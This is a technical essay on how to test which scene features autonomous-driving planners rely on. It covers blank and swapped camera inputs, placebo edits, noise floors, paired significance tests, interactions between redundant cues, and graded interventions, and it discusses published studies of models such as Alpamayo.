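| Scene | Human driver | Plan with cameras | Plan without cameras | Error with cameras | Error without cameras | Change in plan |
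|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 20 m | 18 m | 22 m | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| Empty road | 30 m | 29 m | 30 m | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m |
| Queue ahead | 10 m | 10 m | 11 m | 0 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Average | | | | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |

The average error stays at 1 m, although the plan changes in every scene, by 2 m on average. Near the van, the two plans are equally far from the human's position, on opposite sides. In one of the remaining two scenes the error falls, and in the other it rises by the same amount.

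The two errors still set limits on the change in plan:

difference between the two errors ≤ change in plan ≤ sum of the two errors

These limits hold at every point of a path. They also hold for averages if the errors with and without the image cover the same scenes and times. For Impromptu-VLA in open loop, they mean that removing the image changed the plan by between 0.02 and 0.64 m on average. The upper limit is about 29 times the lower, so we can tell almost nothing from the published errors about how much the model depends on the image. A large rise in error proves that the plan changed, but the plan may also have changed substantially when the error stays the same, unless both errors are very small.

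Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran Alpamayo-1.5 on 120 recorded clips with its full input, then with blank cameras, and then without its ego history. They directly measured how far the plan moved along the road and sideways.

Removing the ego history moved the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve on another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds of pedestrians. The difference mostly disappeared for sideways movement. A tester should therefore compare a feature's effect with the effect of blanking the cameras in each direction separately. Suppose blanking the cameras moves the plan 0.5 m along the road and 2 m sideways, and turning a light red shortens the plan by 0.4 m. That is 80% of the movement along the road from blanking the cameras, but only about a fifth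 of the combined movement of 2.06 m.

When the plan barely changes, the weak response is probably due to the model rather than the measure. Cercola and colleagues compared simulated scenes with and without a stationary obstacle ahead. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the network's internal visual features, yet 58.1% of the planned paths in the obstacle scenes ran into the obstacle. Information about the obstacle had reached the network from the camera, but it had too little influence on the plan.

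### Is a blank image a fair comparison?

A blank image, like an impossible scene, differs from a driving model's training data, so the model's response may reflect the image's strangeness as well as the lost information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out parts of an image can push an image classifier towards unrelated answers and disrupt its use of the parts that remain. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant areas of a medical image pushed the model towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

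A driving model might brake hard for a blank grey image just because the image is unusual. Suppose blanking the image moves the plan by 3 m, with 2 m due to this reaction and 1 m due to lost information. A feature effect of 0.3 m is then 10% of the total but 30% of the part due to lost information. The tester cannot separate the two parts with blank images alone.

This objection matters more when the response is large. If the plan hardly changes even though the image is both empty and strange, the test is very unlikely to register one small feature. But a large response might be mostly a reaction to the image's strangeness, so it is weaker evidence that the test can register ordinary details.

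One alternative is to leave the image out altogether, as He and colleagues did. Many current models divide an image into pieces called tokens, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that dropping the tokens for an area distorted a classifier's answers much less than blacking the area out. However, not every driving model can run without images, and even for those that can, an input without images may be unusual.

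Another option is to train a separate model without images, so that missing images are normal for it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with a vision-language model and driving scenes from nuPlan. The model trained without images scored 92.92 in open loop and 92.54 in closed loop. A model trained with images and written reasoning scored slightly lower, at 92.56 and 92.38. Like the Ego-MLP result, this shows that the test does not require cameras, but not whether a model that has cameras uses them.

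An image from another scene avoids most of the strangeness because it is an ordinary street view, only of the wrong place. When Song and colleagues showed contradictory scenes to the model trained with images, its scores barely changed (92.36 and 92.27). Randomly cropping the correct images and adding noise lowered the scores more, to 91.86 and 90.79. This is what one would expect if the model reacted more to strangeness than to content, but the differences are small and the paper gives no uncertainty ranges for them.

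They conclude that the model's planning is "effectively visually inert". That is slightly too strong, because different plans can get similar scores. Comparing the two plans for each scene would show whether they differ. The closed-loop score also barely changed, so running a test in closed loop does not by itself make it sensitive to what the camera sees.

The choice of the other scene affects the result. If both images show an empty, straight road, the plan may stay the same even if the model depends heavily on its cameras. If the new image shows a stationary queue while the ego history shows a steady 50 km/h, the two inputs contradict each other. It is better to use several images for each scene, all recorded at a similar speed but requiring a different action.

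It is best to replace the camera image both with a grey image and with images from other scenes, and to report the feature's effect relative to each. If changing the feature moves the plan by 0.3 m, a grey image moves it by 3 m and images from other scenes move it by 1.5 m, the feature's effect is 10% of the first and 20% of the second. Either way, its influence is modest. If a grey image moves the plan by 3 m but images that call for a different action move it by only 0.1 m, most of the 3 m is probably a reaction to an unusual input, and the tester should not use it for comparison.

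## Telling a real response from noise and editing marks

Many driving models plan a slightly different path each time they run, even on identical images. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model writes a short piece of reasoning, then a second network, the action expert, refines random numbers in ten steps into accelerations and curvatures, which give the path (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*). Different random numbers lead to a different path. If the planned path moves 0.4 m after a tester erases a parked van, the cause may be the random numbers or marks left by the editing tool rather than the van's absence, so the tester has to measure both effects.

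### Average and final path deviation

A planned path is a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at set times. If the model samples K paths for one input, the tester can average them waypoint by waypoint and then compare the mean paths for the two inputs:

average path deviation = (1/T) × Σ ‖ mean position at waypoint t, edited − mean position at waypoint t, original ‖

final path deviation = ‖ mean position at waypoint T, edited − mean position at waypoint T, original ‖

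T is the number of waypoints, the sum runs over all of them, and the double bars denote straight-line distance in metres. If the mean paths are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 m apart at three waypoints, the average deviation is 0.47 m and the final deviation is 0.9 m. A steady change in braking makes the gap grow with the square of time, as in this example, so over many waypoints the average deviation is about a third of the final one.

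Averaging the sampled paths can hide a response. If half the paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs straight through it. An edit that makes every path go straight ahead would leave that mean unchanged. Counting how many paths stop or pass on each side, in addition to taking the mean, helps reveal such changes.

### Why noise looks like an effect

Path deviation is never negative, so averaging it across scenes doesn't cancel real effects in opposite directions, but it doesn't cancel random differences either. If noise moves the path 0.3 m one way or the other in every scene, the average deviation is 0.3 m. Adding scenes makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

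The noise floor is the average deviation that noise alone produces. We can calculate it for one waypoint by assuming that the sampled positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s both along and across the road.

1. The mean of K samples has a variance of s²/K on each axis.
2. The difference between two independent means has twice that variance, 2s²/K, so its standard deviation is s√(2/K).
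3. The distance combines two such differences at right angles. Its average is √(π/2) times their standard deviation.

noise floor = s × √(2/K) × √(π/2) = s × √(π/K)

With s = 1 m and K = 16, two sets of paths from the same image lie 0.44 m apart on average. This noise floor is 1.77 m with one path from each run and 0.22 m with 64, so halving it takes four times as many samples. With 16 samples, noise alone exceeds 0.87 m in one scene out of 20, so a deviation of 0.6 m in a single scene could easily be noise.

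Simply subtracting the floor from the measured average gives the wrong answer, because noise and a real shift combine as squares:

average squared distance = (real shift)² + 4s²/K

In the same example, noise contributes 0.25 m² to the mean square. A real shift of 0.3 m adds only 0.09 m², which raises the root mean square from 0.50 to 0.58 m. Subtracting the noise's 0.25 m² from the total of 0.34 m² leaves 0.09 m², and the square root of that is the real shift, 0.3 m.

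Real paths rarely scatter this neatly. They usually vary more along the road than across it, and at a junction some may stop while others drive on. The formula is good for planning a test, but the tester should measure the actual noise floor by running the unedited images again with new random numbers.

### Reusing the random seed

If the tester uses the same random seeds for both images, both sets of paths start from the same random numbers, and part of the noise cancels. If ρ is the correlation between the matching samples, the floor becomes:

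noise floor with shared seeds = s × √(π(1 − ρ)/K)

A correlation of 0.75 halves the floor from 0.44 to 0.22 m. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, also found that shared seeds help when the paired outcomes are positively correlated and are no better than independent seeds when they are uncorrelated.

The correlation can disappear if the two runs stop using the same random numbers at the same steps. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of infectious disease, where one extra infection changes the random numbers used for every later event. In a VLA model, one extra word of reasoning could do the same if a single generator supplies random numbers for both the words and the path. The tester can prevent this by saving the path's starting noise and using it for both images.

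Running the same image twice with the same seed should give a deviation of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. If the two paths differ, something in the set-up has probably changed, such as the number of inputs processed together.

But a zero here doesn't mean the floor is zero for two different images. A harmless difference of a few pixels could change one word of the reasoning, and so change the path. To measure the floor with shared seeds, the tester needs a second image that differs only in a way that should not matter.

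### Reruns and placebo edits

In a placebo edit, the tester uses the same tool on an area of the same size but leaves the tested feature as it was. If the test removes a truck, the placebo could regenerate a truck-sized patch of empty road nearby. If the test turns a red lamp green, the placebo could repaint the lamp in its original red.

Each of these comparisons with the original image allows different things to affect the path:

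| Second input | What can move the path |
|---|---|
| Same image, same seed | Faults in the set-up |
| Same image, new seed | Random sampling |
| Same image, passed through the editing software without an edit | Random sampling and file handling |
| Placebo edit | Random sampling, file handling and editing marks |
| Edit of the feature | All of these, and the feature |

Manalu and colleagues ran a check like the third one for their edits to written reasoning. They fed a model's own unedited text back in the same way as the edited versions and had the model plan again.

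Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured the effect of placebo edits on two models that answer questions about images. They erased an object from each of 99 images and asked the models whether it was there. For the placebos, they regenerated two object-sized patches of background in each image. They measured the answers in log-odds, a scale on which a change from 50% to 73% counts as 1. Erasing the object moved the answer by 2.8 to 3.8, while the two placebos moved it by an average of 0.32 to 0.41. The placebo effect was about a tenth of the real one, too small to explain the result.

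The effects of the two placebos for an image differed by only 0.14 to 0.18. If the effects had been unrelated, they would have differed by about twice their average size. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from something both edits shared, rather than from the particular patch. These models don't drive, and a planned path could be more or less sensitive to editing than a yes-or-no answer.

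Mohammad and Younis also asked an unrelated question, whether the scene was indoors. Erasing the object changed that answer by only 0.17 to 0.26. A test of a driving model can include a similar check. On a straight road, for example, turning a distant light green should change the planned speed but hardly move the path sideways.

A good placebo has to resemble the real edit in more than size, because small flaws from regenerating the lane ahead are more likely to matter than those from regenerating a patch of sky. A placebo also cannot show whether the real edit fully removed the object. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 images that Mohammad and Younis had edited, and excluding those images lowered the models' average measured reliance on scene context from 0.274 to 0.228.

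### A shift of one pixel

Small differences in how images are prepared can affect a model's driving. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, trained steering networks on recordings from Estonian rally tracks and tested them in a real car. The networks took images 258 pixels wide, cropped from larger ones. Moving the crop one pixel to the left or right visibly biased the car's position on the road and made certain turns difficult.

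The image covered 90 degrees, so each pixel spanned about a third of a degree, or 12 cm at 20 m. A crop from further left should make the network steer further right, and in closed-loop driving a small bias can build up. The team describes this effect but did not measure it. The networks were small and only steered, so a larger model may be less sensitive.

The team also swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images by mistake. The networks could still drive, but they needed help every 665 to 1,186 m, compared with every 1,199 to 4,232 m once the colours were correct. The drives took place in different seasons, so the comparison is rough.

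An editing tool may return an image a few pixels smaller than the original, and a later step may stretch it back. If the original skips that step, every object in the matched pair may be slightly out of line, and that shift alone may move the model's path. Running the original through the same software, with no edit, removes this difference.

### Removing 3,062 objects one at a time

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested which objects affect the paths planned by Alpamayo 1, formerly Alpamayo-R1. They chose the frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, which gave them 6 to 32 objects per frame. They used Google's Gemini image tool to replace one object at a time with generated background. They then ran the model on the original and edited images with three seeds and compared the mean paths.

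| Object removed | Number | Mean average deviation | Range of the middle half | Mean final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 0.085–0.763 m | 1.889 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 m | 0.117–1.003 m | 1.454 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 0.089–0.703 m | 1.419 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 0.071–0.624 m | 1.399 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 0.059–0.643 m | 1.318 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.054–0.393 m | 0.984 m |

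The final deviation is nearly three times the average in every row, as expected if the planned acceleration had changed. Random variation in acceleration would produce the same ratio, so the final deviations add little independent evidence.

Panda and colleagues don't report a noise floor or how many paths they sampled per run, so it is unclear how much of each figure is noise. The floor must be low in some scenes, because a quarter of the cars produced a deviation of 0.054 m or less. In other scenes, noise could account for most of the deviation. They could estimate the floor by comparing the paths they already have for the unedited images across the three seeds.

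The team ranked the objects in each scene by average deviation. Only 5.7% kept the same rank across the seeds, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there, which suggests that noise was a serious problem. Chance alone would produce lower figures, about 0.4% and 4% across the three runs for a scene with 15 objects, which is about the average here. The rankings therefore contain some information, but too little to identify the most influential object in a particular scene.

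Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. This may be true, especially where several cues call for the same action, but noise alone would also change the rankings. They also report that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, and suggest that the model uses the scene as a whole. However, that figure is close to the 50% expected by chance.

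In 148 of the 210 scenes, the top object's deviation was more than two standard deviations above the scene's mean. An object can appear dominant by chance, because the largest of 15 purely random deviations would typically lie 1.7 to 2 standard deviations above the mean. The median for the top object was 2.35, so the excess over chance is modest.

The effect of size is hard to interpret without placebo edits. Removing larger objects tended to move the path more, with a correlation of 0.25. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. A bus may well matter more than a bicycle because it blocks more of the road, but removing it also makes the tool generate a larger area of background. Placebo edits of several sizes would show how much the size of the generated area matters by itself.

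Traffic lights had a higher mean deviation than cars or people despite being small, which Panda and colleagues consider fitting given the lights' importance on the road. Within scenes, however, traffic lights had the highest deviation in 7.7% of their appearances, barely above the 6.9% for all objects, so their higher mean may partly reflect the kinds of scene they appear in. Buses had the highest deviation in 19.1% of their appearances and trucks in 16.4%. The finding about large vehicles is therefore less likely to be noise, though the problem of size remains.

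The comparison between red and green lights is the most convincing result. Among the 119 lights whose colour the team could identify, removing a red one moved the path by 0.758 m on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.229 m. Both edits remove the same kind of small object with the same tool, so editing marks are unlikely to explain a threefold difference. A simple explanation is that removing a red light takes away a reason to stop, whereas removing a green light usually leaves the car free to go. But noise may also be higher at red lights, if the car stays stopped in some sampled paths and sets off in others. Rerunning the model on the unedited images would show whether it is.

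For all of these results, the team blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model's official description, lists four cameras with four frames each and states that the model is "only tested under this setting". Both images in a pair had the same gaps, so the gaps alone can't explain a difference in the model's responses. They may still change how strongly the model responds, for example because a single image doesn't show which cars are moving. The difference between red and green lights is therefore good evidence about how the model behaves with this reduced input, but weaker evidence about how it normally drives.

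### The changes inside the network

Panda and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for the original and edited images, layer by layer. In the language model, the activity was almost the same for both versions up to layer 15. After that, it diverged most for buses, less for trucks and hardly at all for cars. The difference was tiny where the language model feeds into the action expert, but grew more than a hundredfold on average inside the expert.

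In the vision encoder, which processes the image first, the reported differences at the removed object's position are about -0.0000001. These values are probably rounding errors, because the measure is one minus the cosine similarity, which cannot be negative. It is also odd that removing a whole bus would change almost nothing there, which casts doubt on this part of the measurement.

Panda and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the handover and the path's error, then sorted the removals by whether each change was above or below its median. In about 17% of cases, the change at the handover was below its median but the change in error was above its own. They infer that some influence bypasses the point they measured. Sampling noise could also explain these cases, because the expert starts from random numbers.

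### A worked test on 200 pairs

Stopping at a junction is a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs a different calculation from path deviation. In this invented test, a tester erases the stop line from 200 scenes and counts how often the model plans to stop:

| | Stops without the line | Drives on without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with the line | 80 | 30 |
| Drives on with the line | 6 | 84 |

The model stops in 110 of the original scenes and 86 of the edited ones. The effect of the line is (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points.

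The 164 scenes with the same outcome in both versions don't show which way the line pushes the model. If erasing the line had no effect, the 36 scenes that changed should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, measures how far the split is from even:

McNemar's statistic = (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576/36 = 16

Chance produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 16 or more in fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the 110 stops and the 86 stops as coming from separate sets of scenes, the equivalent statistic would be only 5.8.

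The tester then makes a placebo edit in each scene by regenerating a strip of plain road of the same size. In 10 scenes the car stops only in the original, and in 8 it stops only in the placebo version. The placebo effect is 1 percentage point, and McNemar's statistic is (10 − 8)²/18 = 0.2. The 95% range for the effect is about 6 to 18 points for the stop line and −3 to 5 points for the placebo, so random sampling and editing marks are both unlikely to explain the main result.

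The placebo changed the outcome in 18 scenes, half as many as the real edit did. A tester who reported only that "the decision changed in 18% of scenes" would count this noise as dependence. Like path deviation, the share of changed decisions cannot be negative.

A direct comparison of the version without the line and the placebo version comes closest to isolating the line's effect, because both carry editing marks.

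### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on the size of the effect and how often noise changes the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect when the outcome changes in 18% of pairs, a tester needs about 100 pairs. For a 3-point effect when the outcome changes in 10% of pairs, the tester needs about 870. Even if no outcome changes in 200 pairs, the true rate of change could be as high as 1.5%.

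Extra seeds reduce the noise within each scene, but they don't replace extra scenes. Running 200 scenes with three seeds each gives a better estimate for those 200 scenes, but it doesn't produce 600 independent pairs.

### Testing many features at once

If a tester tries 20 features that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false finding is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 features, this raises the threshold for McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 9.1. The stop line's statistic of 16 is still well above it.

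The number of tests includes every output and threshold the tester tried. A tester who looked at speed, sideways position and stopping for each of 20 features made 60 tests.

Ranking objects has the same problem, because some object has to come first in every scene. In one of Panda and colleagues' scenes, it was a tennis racket. With 210 scenes and more than 3,000 removals, a few unlikely objects will probably rank first even if the model ignores tennis rackets. To check whether the racket mattered, the tester could repeat the removal with new seeds and add placebo edits of the same size. If the effect persists, the tester could then test tennis rackets in other scenes.

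### Scenes that are not independent

The 200 pairs provide less evidence if they come from only 20 junctions, with ten frames from each. Frames from the same junction share a layout, and often the same light and traffic, so the model may respond to all ten in the same way. A common approximation for the effective number of pairs is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs from each junction, and r is the correlation between responses at the same junction. With n = 200, m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 200 pairs are worth about 36 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 5.5. Dividing McNemar's statistic by the same factor lowers it from 16 to 2.9, which is no longer convincing.

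Using one frame per junction avoids this problem. If that leaves too few pairs, the tester can average the effect within each junction and treat the 20 averages as the data.

Panda and colleagues used only one frame per scene, but they compared up to 32 edited images with the same original. If random sampling gave an unusual path for that original, every object in the scene would seem influential. Their 531 traffic lights therefore count as far fewer than 531 independent tests. Sampling more paths for the original than for each edited image would reduce this shared error with little extra computation, because each scene has only one original.

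## Testing several cues together when one is not enough

Cues are redundant if each is enough on its own to produce the same action, as a red light and a stopped car may be. Removing one of them then changes little, and the test misses the dependence. To find it, the tester has to vary both cues, as in this invented example:

| Light | Stopped car ahead | Scenes in which the model plans to stop |
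|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 98% |
| Red | No | 95% |
| Green | Yes | 96% |
| Green | No | 5% |

Turning the light green lowers the stopping rate by 2 percentage points if there is a stopped car, and by 90 if there is not. In 200 scenes with a stopped car, a 2-point drop is about four scenes. Even if all four change in the same direction, chance alone would produce that one time in eight, so the tester would probably conclude that the model ignores the light.

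Many real scenes have this problem. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crosswalk and two red lights, each of which is a reason for the car to stop. Erasing any one of them leaves the other two. They see this as a fundamental limit of removing single objects, and it may be one reason, besides noise, why their object rankings were so unstable.

*LightEMMA* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 general-purpose vision-language models on planning a path from one front-camera image and three seconds of motion history. In one recorded scene, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at a red light, the same two cues as in the table. Some models planned to brake abruptly, and others planned to drive on through the junction. Qiao and colleagues describe the first group as reacting to the red light, but the stopped vehicle could have caused the same braking. The second group's plans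 are easier to interpret because both cues were present and neither made these models stop.

### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a cue is its average effect over the states of the other cue. For the light, this is (2 + 90)/2 = 46 points. For the stopped car, it is (3 + 91)/2 = 47 points. The interaction is how much the effect of one cue changes when the other is present:

interaction = (both − car only) − (light only − neither) = (98 − 96) − (95 − 5) = −88 points

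Some textbooks halve this number. An interaction of zero would mean the light has the same effect with or without a stopped car. A large negative interaction means either cue can replace the other.

A large positive interaction means the model needs both cues to stop. Suppose another model stops in 98% of scenes with a red light and a stopped car, and in 5% of all other scenes. Its interaction is +93 points. Removing either cue from the full scene lowers the stopping rate by 93 points, but adding either one to an empty road doesn't change it. Testing only by adding cues will therefore miss cues that work together, just as testing only by removing them will miss redundant ones.

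The tester should report all four stopping rates, because the main effect of 46 points does not describe the light's effect in any actual scene. Some interaction is unavoidable in these rates, since they cannot exceed 100% and adding the separate effects of 90 and 91 points to the starting rate of 5% would give 186%. It also helps to record the point at which the model starts to brake, which has no such ceiling. If the model brakes earlier with both cues than with either alone, it is using both, even when one cue would be enough to make it stop.

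With edited photographs, the four versions also contain different amounts of editing. If the original shows both cues, the versions with one cue have one edit each, and the version with neither has two. Placebo edits can give every version the same number of edited areas.

### When there are more than two cues

Each extra yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations, so testing all 1,024 combinations of ten cues in 200 scenes would take 204,800 versions. Statisticians often test only a chosen subset, an approach called a fractional factorial design.

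This saves work but can mislead badly when cues are redundant. Suppose the tester adds a stop line to the example, and the model ignores it. The tester runs four of the eight combinations:

| What the scene contains | Scenes in which the model plans to stop |
|---|---|
| Red light only | 95% |
| Stopped car only | 96% |
| Stop line only | 5% |
| All three | 98% |

The estimated effect of each cue is the average rate with it minus the average rate without it. For the light, this gives (95 + 98)/2 − (96 + 5)/2 = 46 points, which is correct. For the stop line, it gives (5 + 98)/2 − (95 + 96)/2 = −44 points, as if the line made the model much less likely to stop. The −44 is half the interaction between the light and the car, which these four runs cannot separate from the effect of the line.

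Larger designs avoid this mistake. A tester who runs 16 of the 32 combinations for five cues, or 128 of the 1,024 for ten, can separate all the main effects and two-cue interactions from one another. But these designs rely on interactions among three or more cues being small. If any one of three cues is enough to make the model stop, the three-cue interaction is as large as the main effects.

When redundancy is likely, it is safer to start by testing the full scene, the empty scene, each cue alone, and the full scene with one cue removed at a time. For ten cues, this takes 22 versions. If a cue works alone but removing it makes no difference, it probably has a substitute. The tester can then look for the substitute by removing that cue together with each of the others in turn.

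Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, use similar tests on planners with six cameras. They divide the images into small regions and give a set of regions two scores. The first is high if the planned path stays almost the same when only those regions remain, and the second is high if the path moves a lot when those regions are removed. They warn that a high first score with a low second one may only indicate redundant background. In the stopping example, however, the red light would get these scores even though the model uses it, so this combination needs a follow-up test.

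Trying every set of regions is impossible, so Yang and colleagues build the set one region at a time, always adding the one that most improves the combined score. In the stopping example, this search would choose the car first and then the light, because removing both lowers the stopping rate from 98% to 5%. The method replaces everything outside the chosen regions with a fixed value, so some of its test images are mostly blank, which may partly affect the order in which it chooses regions.

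They also found that measures of how concentrated a planner's reliance is could help predict which of its paths would hit something. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from these measures scored about 0.77 for each of three planners. Predictions from the counts and positions of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64. This fits the idea that relying on very little of the scene is risky and that redundancy can help, for example when a lorry hides the traffic light.

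Another approach is to divide the total effect among the cues with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The tester adds the cues one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. In the stopping example:

| Order | Change from the light | Change from the car |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then car | 90 | 3 |
| Car, then light | 2 | 91 |
| Average | 46 | 47 |

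The averages add up to 93 points, the full difference between an empty green junction and one with both cues. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists this among the properties of Shapley values. They also give zero to a cue that never changes the output and equal values to cues with identical contributions.

Exact values still require testing every combination of cues. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of software agents, samples combinations at random instead. Twenty cues have more than a million combinations, but sampling 100 random orders of the cues requires at most about 1,900 versions of each scene.

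Two models can have similar Shapley values but differ in the way that matters most for safety. The model that needs both cues stops 98% of the time when both are present and 5% of the time otherwise. Each cue therefore has a value of 46.5 points, almost the same as for the model that stops at either cue. Yet on an empty road, the model that stops at either cue stops at 95% of red lights, while the model that needs both drives through 95% of them. Shapley values are useful for ranking a long list of cues, but the tester then needs the individual stopping rates for the cues at the top.

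### Changing a feature in steps

A pair compares only two values of a feature. A model may respond only once the feature passes some threshold, or its response may reverse as the feature changes further. A graded test changes the feature in steps and records the output at each one.

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, presented such a test at the 2026 WACV computer vision conference. They used an image editor with a setting for how closely it follows an instruction. Raising the setting gradually turned a light-furred dog into a dark-furred one. Their score is the average steepness of the model's response:

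score = (1/n) × Σ | slope of the output at step x |

Here *n* is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. As with path deviation, changes in opposite directions do not cancel.

Penzel and Denzler tried this on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. As the light dog's fur darkened, the last two networks' predictions switched according to the fur colour. The first network classified the animal as a dog at every step.

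The scores alone do not show this difference. For this dog, they were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the two networks with biased training and 0.0099 for the other. All three outputs changed by similar amounts, but only two switched between "dog" and "cat". A driving test should likewise record where the plan switches from driving on to stopping, as well as its average change.

Noise can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and compare the resulting scores with the original. If the order of the steps makes no difference, the changes are probably random. Darkening the background passed this test for all three networks, but its scores were at most 0.0006 and no answer flipped, so a systematic response can still be too small to matter.

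Penzel and Denzler found a clearer threshold in networks that diagnose skin cancer. In one training set, half the images of harmless moles contained coloured patches. They blended patches like these into ten images of melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and made them gradually more opaque. On average, the output of one network trained on that set changed from melanoma to harmless. The output of the same type of network trained without patches hardly changed.

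They illustrate a reversal with an imagined network that estimates age. The network might predict an older age as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then a younger age again as the hair turns fully white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white hair could therefore show no effect.

CLIP, a network that scores how well text matches an image, was tested on unedited photographs of toy animals on a turntable. It matched each toy to its correct name best from the side and worst from the front or back. Comparing only the front and back views would have suggested that orientation hardly matters.

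The same can happen in driving. In this invented example, the tester moves a parked van into the lane in steps of 0.5 m:

| Position of the van | Sideways shift of the planned path | Distance covered in three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the lane | 0 m | 30 m |
| 0.5 m into the lane | 0.5 m | 29 m |
| 1 m into the lane | 1.0 m | 27 m |
| 1.5 m into the lane | 1.4 m | 22 m |
| 2 m into the lane | 0 m | 9 m |

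The model steers around the van until the gap is too narrow, then plans to stop behind it. Comparing only the first and last positions would show no sideways response. The distance covered falls sharply at the last step, so the model changes its plan somewhere between 1.5 and 2 m, and the tester can try smaller steps in that range.

A simulator suits this kind of test because it can move the van by an exact distance. The steps on an image editor's strength setting don't correspond to a fixed amount of change, so one step may darken the fur much more than the next.

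The results may not apply to a later version of the model either. Penzel and Denzler tracked how strongly networks responded to grey hair in one photograph during training. In one type of network, the response rose and fell sharply from one training round to the next, even late in training, although the network classified the unedited photograph correctly after every round.

### Making two cues disagree

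In a cue-conflict test, two features point to different answers, and the tester records which one the model follows. In the best-known example, a study of object recognition called *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

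Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it only 22.1% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same type of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The original network's preference for texture therefore came at least partly from its training images.

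Later work questioned whether the test compared shape and texture fairly, because style transfer had spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion as the background changed gradually from white to the full texture, so the result depended partly on how much texture the image contained.

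Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add two objections. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of shape, and people gave their answers by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Instead of a conflict, they suppressed one feature at a time. Cutting the image into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffling them disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shapes. A smoothing filter reduced texture but kept most edges, and a greyscale version had no colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

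| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. Their evidence for local shape is good, but the comparison with texture is uneven. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. The shuffling also created a grid of false edges. Some of the gap between 28% and 80% may therefore come from the difference in strength between the two edits.

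Redundancy is also a problem for suppression. If a network can recognise a cat by either its shape or its fur, smoothing the fur will hardly lower the network's accuracy, just as turning the light green hardly affects a model behind a stopped car. Burgert and colleagues partly address this by also suppressing two features at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and near zero with only colour.

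The two experiments are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and Burgert and colleagues measured how well a network performs when one cue is weakened. A network could follow texture when cues conflict and still perform adequately on ordinary photographs with the texture weakened.

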